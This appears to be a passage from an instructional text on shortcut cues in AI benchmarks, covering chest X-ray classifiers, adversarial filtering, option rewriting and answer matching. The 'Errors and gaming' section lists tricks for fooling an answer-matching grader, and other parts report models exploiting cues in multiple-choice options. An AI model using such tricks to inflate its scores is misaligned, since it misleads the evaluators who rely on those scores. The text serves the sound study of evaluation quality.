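You can test a model on data from another source without first guessing which cue it might use. If accuracy falls sharply, something in the original data may have made the task easier.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". It got 94.0 percent right on messages from the same source, but only 57.3 percent on a separate religion dataset. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

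The researchers also trained a version without many of the irrelevant words. It scored 88.6 percent on the newsgroup messages and 69.0 percent on the other dataset. The original test would have favoured the worse classifier. But the better one also lost almost 20 points on the new data, so the removed words can't explain the whole drop.

In medicine, the best-known examples involve chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that classifiers trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem with COVID-19 classifiers. One reason is that hospitals differ in their equipment and in how many of their patients have a disease. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner.

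A simple calculation shows how much a model can gain from recognising the hospital. Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, with 300 cases of pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. Consider a rule that answers "pneumonia" for every X-ray from the first hospital:

correct on patients with pneumonia: 300 / 310 = 97 percent

correct on patients without it: 990 / 1,690 = 59 percent

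The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 78 percent. Within either hospital, the rule gives everyone the same answer, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. An auditor can therefore detect this shortcut by scoring each hospital separately, without collecting new data.

Similar scores on data from two sources don't rule out a shortcut. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about X-rays from two collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Balanced accuracy ranked the systems almost identically on both. One system, LLaVA-Med-7B, ignored the X-rays in both collections, so comparing its two scores would not have exposed this.

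### Automatic search with SpurLens

A language model can suggest what usually appears near an object, and a program can then test each suggestion on real photographs. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates this search for vision-language models.

1. Ask GPT-4 for 32 things that often appear with the object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Remove duplicates, parts of the object itself, and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.
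2. Run an object detector on a large set of photographs and rank them by how confidently it finds each suggested cue.
3. For each cue, take the 50 or 100 photographs at the top of the ranking and the same number at the bottom.
4. Ask the model whether the object is in each photograph, using three different wordings.
5. Subtract the share of "yes" answers in the bottom group from the share in the top group, and keep the cue with the largest gap.

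The researchers did this separately for photographs with and without the object. When the object is present, a positive gap means that the cue helps the model recognise it. When the object is absent, a positive gap means that the cue leads the model to report it anyway.

Llama 3.2, for example, recognised 96 percent of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83 percent of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. When no hydrant was present, it was seven times as likely to report one in a street scene as in a random photograph. The table shows averages over many kinds of object, from a subset of ImageNet and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

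| Model | Recognition gap, ImageNet (points) | Recognition gap, COCO (points) | False "yes" with the cue, COCO (%) | False "yes" without the cue, COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.7 | 15.2 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.7 | 14.8 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 15.7 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.9 | 20.4 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

These gaps are probably overestimates, because the method keeps the largest of many. Suppose a model recognises an object 90 percent of the time whether or not any cue is present. With 100 photographs in each group, the standard error of a gap is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 4.2 points. If the program tests 20 cues and their gaps are independent, the largest will average about 8 points by chance. Averaging over many kinds of object doesn't remove this bias, because the program picks the largest gap for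 each kind.

Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and reported that the effects were statistically significant. This is evidence that the effects exist, but it doesn't establish their exact size. To estimate the size better, an auditor could use half of the photographs to choose the cue and the other half to measure its gap.

As in CounterAnimal, the photographs with and without a cue may differ in other ways, such as object size. Each model gets its own set of cues, so the researchers advise against using the results to compare models.

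SpurLens can find only cues that a language model would suggest and an object detector can recognise. GPT-4 would be unlikely to suggest a source tag as a cue for horses, or blue padding as a cue for aeroplanes. The method is better at finding things that often appear with an object, such as the bird feeder that led LLaVA to report birds that weren't there.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted the parts of the input that showed the object. On COCO, three open models still reported the object in 35 to 40 percent of the pictures with the cue and in 15 to 16 percent of those without it. The cue clearly made the models more likely to report the object, though the shape of the deleted area may also have revealed it. Telling these models which cue was strongest did not reliably reduce the recognition gap in ordinary photographs.

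### Hiding the evidence

An auditor can also hide the evidence that a model should rely on. If the model still reports a disease after the auditor hides the diseased part of an X-ray, it must be using some other cue.

Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, apply this idea to vision-language models that write reports on chest X-rays. Their benchmark uses two collections in which boxes mark the location of each disease. It compares a model's report on the original X-ray with its reports after certain boxes have been covered, and looks for two kinds of error:

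- In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a disease whose own region is hidden.
- In a contextual shortcut, the model becomes worse at detecting a disease whose region is visible because other diseases are hidden.

The results varied widely across eight models and between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports on the original X-rays did not necessarily rely most on the right regions. However, a contextual shortcut is not always a fault, since some diseases occur together and a doctor may use one as evidence for another.

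Covering part of an X-ray also creates an unnatural image, which could by itself change a model's answer. Lotfinia and colleagues controlled for this by covering an area of the same size elsewhere. They used 452 questions about diseases that were present and whose location a radiologist had marked. The table shows the percentage of each model's correct answers that changed. The "matched" area was usually the mirror image of the marked region, on the other side of the chest.

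| Model | Marked region hidden | Corner hidden | Matched area hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Hiding the marked region changed Gemma's answers more often than hiding the matched area did, by about 20 percentage points. For Qwen, the difference was only 4 points, but it would have been about 8 if the comparison had been with a hidden corner, so the choice of control area matters. Results also varied widely between diseases. Hiding the region changed 70 percent of MedGemma's correct answers for fluid in the lungs (edema), but for lung opacity it changed no more than 4 percent for any of the first four models in the table.

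An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologist had marked more than one region for the disease, and the researchers hid only one of them. In the cases with only one marked region, Gemma's figure was higher than in the full set (37.6 percent, compared with 29.8), but Qwen's was lower (13.3 percent, compared with 17.5). The black box used to hide a region can also leave a clue. If it fits closely around an enlarged heart, for example, its size may show that the heart is too large.

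Testing a model with one kind of change may not be enough, as the image-only classifier shows. Hiding the marked region rarely affected its answers, but Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. The classifier changed 59.5 percent of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite answer, but only 17.7 percent when it had the same answer. It was therefore using information related to the disease, which may have come from a shortcut elsewhere in the X-ray or from real signs of disease outside that region.

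The models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region than when it did not, so their confidence did not help to distinguish these cases.

### Looking for a cue inside the model

A probe, like those used to look for mirages, can test whether a model's activations contain information about a cue. But a model may contain this information without using it. Singh (2026) proposes a way to distinguish models that use the information from those that only contain it, in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*.

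Singh added a cue to most of the film reviews in a training set, then trained two language models, each with about a billion parameters, to classify reviews as positive or negative. In one experiment, negative reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. In another, reviews began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", depending on their label. A third experiment used word overlap in MultiNLI as the cue.

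For each layer, Singh trained one probe to predict the correct label and another to predict the cue. Each probe has a list of weights, *w*, and the proposed measure is how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

|cos(*w*_label, *w*_cue)|

The measure is 0 if the directions are unrelated and 1 if they are the same or exactly opposite. When the upper- or lower-case cue was added to 99 percent of the training reviews, Llama's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93.2 to 49.0 percent, and the measure reached 0.28. With the speaker labels, the measure stayed below 0.01 for both models, although the probes could easily detect the cue. Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its direction aligns with the label's direction.

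The results for the speaker labels don't fit this well. Llama scored about 30 points lower without the labels than with them. That is twice the difference for word overlap, even though the measure was higher for word overlap. A low value therefore doesn't rule out a harmful shortcut. The study is also small, with one random seed and only 100 or 500 examples for the probes. Someone also has to label the cue before training a probe, so this method can examine a suspected cue but can't find an unknown one.

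### Confirming a suspected cue

A map, a drop in accuracy or a probe can suggest a cue, but confirming that the model uses it requires changing the cue and seeing what happens to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the horse tag by both removing it from horse images and adding it to an image of a car.

1. Choose new images rather than the ones that suggested the cue. Otherwise, chance patterns in those images may seem to confirm it.

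2. Remove the cue from images that contain it, leave the object unchanged, and record how often the answer changes.

3. Add the cue to images that lack it and that the model puts in other classes. The share that moves into the suspected class is the measure Adebayo and colleagues used to identify faulty classifiers.

4. Make a control edit of the same size in the same place. Suppose that adding a source tag turns 130 of 200 other pictures into "horse", while adding a line of meaningless marks does so for 6. The tag's effect is then (130 − 6) / 200, or 62 percentage points.

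5. Count how many test images contain the cue, since that share limits how much of the score can depend on it.

Removing a cue may have little effect if the model can use another one instead. A classifier that associates both snow and pine trees with wolves may still label a picture "wolf" when only the snow is removed. Adding snow to a husky picture that has neither cue is more likely to reveal that the classifier uses snow.

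## Repairing a test or changing its format

An auditor who has confirmed a cue can delete the items that contain it, rewrite them, or change how models give their answers. Each remedy can introduce new problems, so a repaired test needs the same checks as the original.

| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete items that a model finds easy | Cues that this model can use, even unknown ones | A smaller test | Other models find other cues, and sound easy items disappear |
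| Rewrite the wrong options | Differences in length, style and plausibility | Expert time | The new options contain new cues |
| Add edited copies with a different right answer | The advantage of ignoring the edited part | Expert time | The edits leave a pattern of their own |
| Replace an option with "none of the above" | Some of the benefit of elimination | Very little | Scores fall because models avoid the new option |
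| Take the options away | All cues in the options | Many questions become unusable | The grader makes mistakes, or models learn to exploit it |

### Adversarial filtering in SWAG and HellaSwag

Adversarial filtering uses a model to choose the items or wrong options for a test, keeping those that are hard for the model. *SWAG* (2018) applied it to a test in which a model reads a video caption and picks what happens next from four endings. The correct ending is the video's actual next caption. Wrong endings written by people contain artefacts, so *SWAG* generated them with a language model and filtered the output.

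1. Have the language model write far more wrong endings for each caption than the test needs.
2. Split the items at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, replace the generated endings that the classifier easily recognises with others from the pool.
5. Repeat with a new split and a new classifier until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
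6. Have people check the result and remove any "wrong" ending that could be right.

SWAG's filter combined four simple models that used stylistic features such as word choice and length. Filtering reduced their joint accuracy from 60 percent to nearly chance. But BERT soon scored over 86 percent on the finished test, close to the human score of 88.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT chose the right endings in SWAG. When they trained and tested it on the endings without the captions, it still got 74.8 percent right. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it got 60.4 percent. BERT had largely learned to recognise machine-written text by its vocabulary.

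They then repeated the filtering with a large version of BERT as the classifier. Its accuracy never fell below about 75 percent on endings from SWAG's language model, but it fell below 30 percent on endings from GPT, a better language model. Filtering only selects from existing candidates, so it can't remove a flaw that all of them share.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them, and added how-to articles to the video captions. People got 95.6 percent of the finished test right, and BERT-Large got 47.3 percent. Before human checks, people got only about 60 percent of the video items right, partly because some generated endings were realistic enough to be correct. Several rounds of replacing such endings raised this to 94 percent.

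The filter worked against the models of 2019, but it did not remove the cues permanently. A classifier trained in 2025 identified the correct answer to 87 percent of HellaSwag questions from the options alone.

### How AFLite removes whole items

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", deletes items instead of replacing options, so it also works on existing datasets. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a large set of pronoun puzzles, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on SNLI, ImageNet and other data.

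1. Train a model on a small share of the items, such as 10 percent, and set those items aside.
2. Use this model to turn every other item into a vector, the list of numbers in its last layer before the output.
3. Split these items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on the vectors in one part and have it predict the labels in the other.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
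5. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until too few items reach the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

If the threshold is 0.75, AFLite can delete an item that the classifiers labelled correctly in 36 of 40 attempts, because its score is 0.90. An item with 20 correct predictions scores 0.50 and stays.

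The average score over all items is the expected accuracy of a linear classifier on items it hasn't seen. Ideally, we would find the subset with the lowest average, but there are far too many subsets to try, so AFLite repeatedly deletes the most predictable items and recalculates the scores. The repetition helps, since RoBERTa scored 62.6 percent on SNLI after the full procedure, compared with 72.1 percent after a single round of filtering with one model.

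The table shows accuracy on SNLI in percent. The columns on the right differ in which model supplied the filter's vectors. The random subset is the same size as the training data filtered with RoBERTa, about 92,000 items instead of the full 550,000.

| Tested on SNLI | All data | Random subset | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7 | 86.0 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
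| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

### Comparing a filter with random removal

Deleting items leaves less training data, which can itself lower accuracy. RoBERTa's score fell by 30.0 points after filtering but by only 4.3 with a random subset of the same size, so the other 25.7 points depend on which items the filter removed. Deleting only test items doesn't affect training, but random removal is still a useful comparison, as it was for VSI-Bench-Debiased.

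Le Bras and colleagues suggest that the drop after filtering means reported performance on these benchmarks might be inflated. Comparing with random removal can't establish this, because it controls for the number of items but not for their difficulty. AFLite deletes items whose labels a linear classifier can predict from RoBERTa's vectors, which are computed from both sentences. An item that RoBERTa solved properly can therefore be just as predictable as one it answered from the word "not" alone.

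AFLite works best when its filter can use the cue but not the intended rule. In a toy experiment, the researchers arranged points in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate, and gave 75 percent of the points an extra feature that revealed the label. AFLite removed most of the points with that feature. In real data, the filter may be able to use the intended rule too. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell by 10.3 points after filtering, so the filter must have removed some items that were simply easy.

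A stricter control would delete the same number of items, but choose ones that models can't solve from the hypothesis alone and solve as often as the originally deleted items when given both sentences. If accuracy fell by as much, the loss of easy items would explain the drop.

The filter also left some known artefacts behind. The hypothesis-only model still scored 48.5 percent, well above one third, although part of that gap could come from an uneven mix of labels in the filtered data.

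Training on filtered data and testing on a different dataset gives better evidence. RoBERTa classified 46.3 percent of HANS's non-entailed subsequence examples correctly after training on a larger filtered version of SNLI, compared with 28.2 percent after training on all of SNLI and 19.6 percent after training on a random subset. But Le Bras and colleagues report results only for the non-entailed half of HANS, where a model would also improve if it had merely become more inclined to answer "non-entailment".

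### Why the filtering model shapes the test

Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 100 items right, and there are 10 items that both get wrong. An evaluator deletes the 80 items that A solved. On the remaining 20, A scores 0 percent and B scores 50 percent, although their scores on the full test were equal. Filtering with B instead would reverse the result.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 models and four datasets. They adapted AFLite to filter only the evaluation items, and used each model in turn as the filter. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests for all models, but each test was disproportionately hard for models built on the same pretrained model as its filter.

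HellaSwag is a partial exception. BERT-Large scored highest on it even though it was the model used for filtering, probably because its lead over the other models of the time outweighed this disadvantage.

Filtering also made the rankings unstable. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the unfiltered MultiNLI items. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, and nearly all were within about ten points of one another. With scores this close, a few items can change a model's rank. On the two multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

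Filtering also biases the sample of items that remain. Phang and colleagues found that the filter kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed. A model may fail such an item because the label is doubtful rather than because the item is hard, and a filter can't distinguish the two cases.

An evaluator who filters a test should therefore leave the filtering model and closely related models out of the comparison, have people check the labels of the remaining items, and also publish scores on the full test. After a single filter failed on the judges' exam, Ovcharov recommended filtering with several unrelated models, which should make the result less dependent on any one of them.

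### Rewriting the options

Rewriting keeps the subject matter of an item, which deletion loses. Most rules for writing options follow from the cues that options-only tests have found:

- Give all options the same form, including units, grammar and level of detail, and a similar length.
- Base each distractor on a mistake that someone could make while answering this question.
- Avoid options that are false whatever the question is.
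- Check that the distractors don't resemble one another more than they resemble the key.

The MMLU-Pro item about the expanding gas breaks the first rule because its key is the only option without a unit. Writing the key as "0 J/K" removes that cue. Under the second rule, "2.9 J/K" would be a suitable wrong option to add, since it is the entropy that the gas itself gains. The question asks for the total change, which is zero because the surroundings lose the same amount. Chandak and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K when given the question without options, so models do make this mistake.

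The last rule is easy to break while following the others. When Ovcharov replaced distractors with matched legal statements, the correct answer stood out from the other options. Anyone who rewrites a test should therefore repeat the options-only check afterwards, with both prompted models and a trained classifier.

Harder distractors alone don't solve the problem. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared how well models could answer MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions from the options alone, after adjusting for chance. Most models did worse on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, than on MMLU, which has four. But reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU.

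### Contrast sets

An evaluator can change the question so that a different option becomes correct, instead of making the options harder to tell apart. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed this method, called contrast sets, for many kinds of test. People who know the task, preferably the makers of the test, slightly edit existing items, usually so that the right answer changes.

For the gas item, the edit could replace "the total change in entropy" with "the change in the entropy of the gas". The ten options stay the same, but the correct answer changes from "0 J/K" to "2.9 J/K". A model that relies only on the options gets at most one version right. A model that knows the formula but overlooks the word "total" also gets one version wrong.

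As with minimal pairs, the figure to report is the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. With two versions of a ten-option question, random guessing gets both right 1 percent of the time.

The balanced photograph pairs in VQA and the rewritten premises of Srikanth and Rudinger work the same way. The main difficulties, which arise in both, are that some items have no suitable edit and that people may disagree about the new answer. The edits can also become a cue. For instance, if every edited item contained "not" and no original did, a model could learn that the word changes the answer. Editors should therefore use several kinds of change and include some edits that leave the answer the same.

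### Replacing an option with "none of the above"

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) removes one option at random from a multiple-choice item and puts "none of the above" at the end of the list. Without the removal, "none of the above" would always be wrong. With it, "none of the above" is right whenever the removed option was the correct answer. This happens in a quarter of the items in a four-option test, so always choosing "none of the above" scores no better than chance.

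The method fails on items where several options are partly right and the key is only the best of them. Removing the key makes the second-best option the best answer, so "none of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such items and left them unchanged. In a hand-labelled sample, the classifier identified 98.9 percent of them. About 20 percent of MMLU items were of this kind.

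Across 18 open models and six benchmarks, with five random versions of each benchmark, average accuracy fell from 70.8 percent on the original tests to 58.5 percent on the new versions. The drop ranged from 7.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 19.7 points for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Some rankings changed noticeably. Qwen2.5-7B was 2 points behind Llama 3.1 70B on the original tests and 12 points behind on the new ones.

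Reasoning step by step did not remove the effect. On three versions of MMLU, scores dropped by an average of 5.2 points with reasoning and 5.6 without. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points when they reasoned.

Elhady and colleagues argue that the new items require more reasoning, since a model has to notice that the right answer is missing. But a dislike of the new option could produce the same drop. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of a four-option test right, and still does when a distractor disappears. If it gets only 30 percent right when the key disappears, its overall score is

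0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5 percent

which is a drop of 12.5 points, about the average they found. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy separately for items with and without the original key.

*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* gives such a breakdown for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The model chose a similar option ("No other option is correct") 58 percent of the time when that option was right, and avoided it 94 percent of the time when it was wrong. So the model rarely chose this option wrongly, but it often picked a wrong answer when the right one was missing.

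The same paper also reports results for the replacement with the question hidden. Reasoning models led other models by 12.6 points on the ordinary options, but by only 5.3 points after the replacement. They chose the new option 56 percent of the time, although it was right in only 25 percent of the items. In their written reasoning, they often treated the task as a trick question. Some of the drop in their lead may therefore come from choosing the new option too often, rather than from weaker clues in the options.

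### Measuring how much the options add

A more direct approach is to ask the same questions with and without options. In *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown did this with 27 models, including OpenAI's o3, and 15 benchmarks. Models should do better with options simply because they can guess, so the researchers subtract the effect of guessing. If *A*_MC is accuracy with *k* options and *A*_FT is accuracy in free text, their measure of exploitation is

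*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT(*k* − 1)/*k*

Suppose a model gets 90 percent of four-option items right with the options and 60 percent without them:

*E* = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20

We get the same result by comparing the real model with one that answers 60 percent of the items from knowledge and guesses on the rest. That model would score 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70 with the options. The real model scored 0.90, so the options gave it 20 points more than guessing would.

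Almost every model did better with the options than knowledge plus guessing would predict. Before the correction for guessing, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without, and reasoning models gained even more. Part of the gain may be harmless, because a model can calculate a slightly wrong number and pick the nearest option, but reasoning models did this in only about 23 percent of the cases they got right with options and wrong without.

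*E* doesn't show that the rest came from flawed items, because the options can also clarify what kind of answer is expected. Grading the free answers too strictly also raises *E*. If the grader in the example had wrongly rejected one in ten correct free answers, the true *A*_FT would be 0.667 and *E* would fall from 0.20 to 0.15. The researchers graded with fixed rules, which can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

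Comparing models by *E* is also risky, because a model that does well in free text can gain little from being shown options. o3 got 77.3 percent right without options, so its *E* on four-option items could be at most 0.17, even with a perfect multiple-choice score.

### Reasoning before the options appear

Raman and colleagues also tested a compromise that keeps automatic grading. The model first reasons about the question without the options, then sees them and must choose a letter without further reasoning. Multiple-choice accuracy in this format remained a good indicator of free-text accuracy, whereas large models that reasoned with the options in view did much better than their free-text answers would predict.

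To check that this advantage didn't come only from clues in the options, the researchers subtracted each model's options-only accuracy from its ordinary score. They also counted an item as solved without exploitation if the model got it right in either free text or the two-step format. Both adjustments make an advantage harder to find, yet all but one of the models compared still had one. Working with the question and the options together therefore helps models in ways that an options-only test can't detect.

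The compromise doesn't suit models that always reason before answering, because they will examine the options in the second step too. Users can switch off reasoning for that step in Qwen3 models, which gained more from seeing the options early than any non-reasoning model did. For a commercial model without such a switch, an evaluator has to remove the options altogether.

### Answer matching

When a question has no answer options, someone has to decide whether "one ninth" and "shorter by a factor of 9" are the same answer. Chandak and colleagues use a second language model for this, a method they call answer matching.

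1. Remove questions that can't be answered without the options or that have several different right answers.
2. Show the tested model only the question and let it answer freely.
3. Give the matcher the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same in this context.
4. Report the share of answers that match.

The matcher doesn't need to solve the question. A judge without a reference answer does, and often accepts wrong answers.

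Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program can check these answers, so the right grades are known. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If both graders accept half of the answers, *P*ₑ is 0.5, so a π of 0.97 means they agree on 98.5 percent of the items, and a π of 0.26 means they agree on 63 percent. The table shows the results for answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

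| Method of evaluation | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option that the model finds most probable after the question | 0.07 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters was far more accurate than a judge with 671 billion parameters and no reference answer. In 85 percent of the cases where multiple choice and the program disagreed, the model had chosen the right option but failed to produce the answer on its own.

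The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matcher and the program grade the same written answer, while the multiple-choice score comes from a separate attempt at the question. A model that solves a problem only some of the time can succeed in one attempt and fail in the other by chance, whatever the format. Measuring the agreement between two free-text attempts would show how much of the gap this explains.

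MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond have answers in ordinary language, which a program can't check, so two of the researchers graded about 800 answers on each benchmark, from four models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. They kept the questions that both thought were specific enough to answer without options and had only one right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The larger matchers, which compare a model's answer with the reference answer, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference answer agreed less with the human graders, and multiple choice agreed even less.

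The human graders also compared each answer with the reference. Their results are good evidence that language models can do this comparison the way people do, but don't show whether the reference answers are right.

### Whether the ranking of models changes

Chandak and colleagues found that several of 17 models changed rank when they wrote their own answers to the same questions instead of choosing from options. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model got 60 percent right. With 126 questions, the margin of error for that score is almost 9 points either way, so only the changes that the researchers marked as statistically significant deserve attention.

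Two evaluations found more stable rankings. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), which asks questions about hospital discharge summaries, compared 23 models in multiple-choice and free-answer formats, with GPT-5.4 scoring the free answers against references. For questions about medical content, the correlation between the two formats was 0.95 for scores and 0.88 for rankings. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) removed the answer options from 150 questions about one day's news and asked them again. Its six models kept the same order, though the study treats the multiple-choice scores as upper bounds on accuracy in open-ended use.

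These results don't strongly contradict the ranking changes. With 23 models and a rank correlation of 0.88, a model's place can still typically differ by about three between the rankings. Multiple choice can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still put two similar models in the wrong order. The answers in these two studies also come from documents or the news, where options may help less than in a physics problem.

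### Errors and gaming

A matcher can itself have a shortcut, such as accepting any answer that mentions the reference somewhere. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, instructed two models to answer in ways that might fool one:

- writing at length;
- offering several vague answers when unsure;
- putting the correct answer first and contradicting it later.

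For the last trick, the model received the answer choices. Four matchers graded the results on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The researchers conclude that the tricks generally didn't raise scores and often lowered them.

Gemma-2-2B, the smallest matcher, was the exception. It gave much higher scores than the others on GPQA-Diamond and sometimes accepted every answer in a group. Each matcher therefore needs to be checked against human grades before use, even though some other small models did well.

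The study is weaker evidence about the several-answers trick than its conclusion suggests. Its detailed GPQA-Diamond results also include small score increases with other matchers, mostly when they could award partial credit. Telling a model to be vague may also make its answer worse, which would lower the score even with a matcher that can be fooled. In the paper's example, the ordinary answer says the wavelengths are one ninth as long, while the vague one gives no number. A cleaner test would add the right answer to a fixed wrong one.

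Khatore and colleagues used the same simple instructions for every question, and note that a stronger attack would adapt to the matcher. A developer who trains a model to maximise a matcher's score would test the matcher much harder than those instructions did. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model is suspect if it does well only with the matcher.

### Questions that need their options

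Removing the options from a multiple-choice test can change what it covers. Many questions, such as "Which of the following is a mammal?", have no single answer without them. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they removed such items. The remaining questions were skewed towards science and engineering, with far fewer from law, psychology and history. A fair comparison of the two formats must therefore use only the remaining questions for both, as theirs did.

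Rewriting a stem can save some of these questions, and a list of acceptable answers can save others. Neither works well for tasks with a huge number of valid answers. If a model has to draw a network containing a loop, for example, checking the drawing for a loop is much easier than comparing it with a reference. Summaries, translations and computer programs also need other kinds of grading. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice for most matchers, because models tended to write longer answers when they saw options. They often solved the problem first and then reconsidered each option.

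In some applications, choosing among given options is the real task. A hospital may want a system to choose among the five drugs it stocks, and an answer naming a sixth would be useless. A test of that system should keep the options and take them from the hospital's actual stock, so that any clue in the list will also be available when the system is in use. An analysis cited by Raman and colleagues found that only about 7 percent of tasks in a collection of ChatGPT conversations resembled multiple choice.
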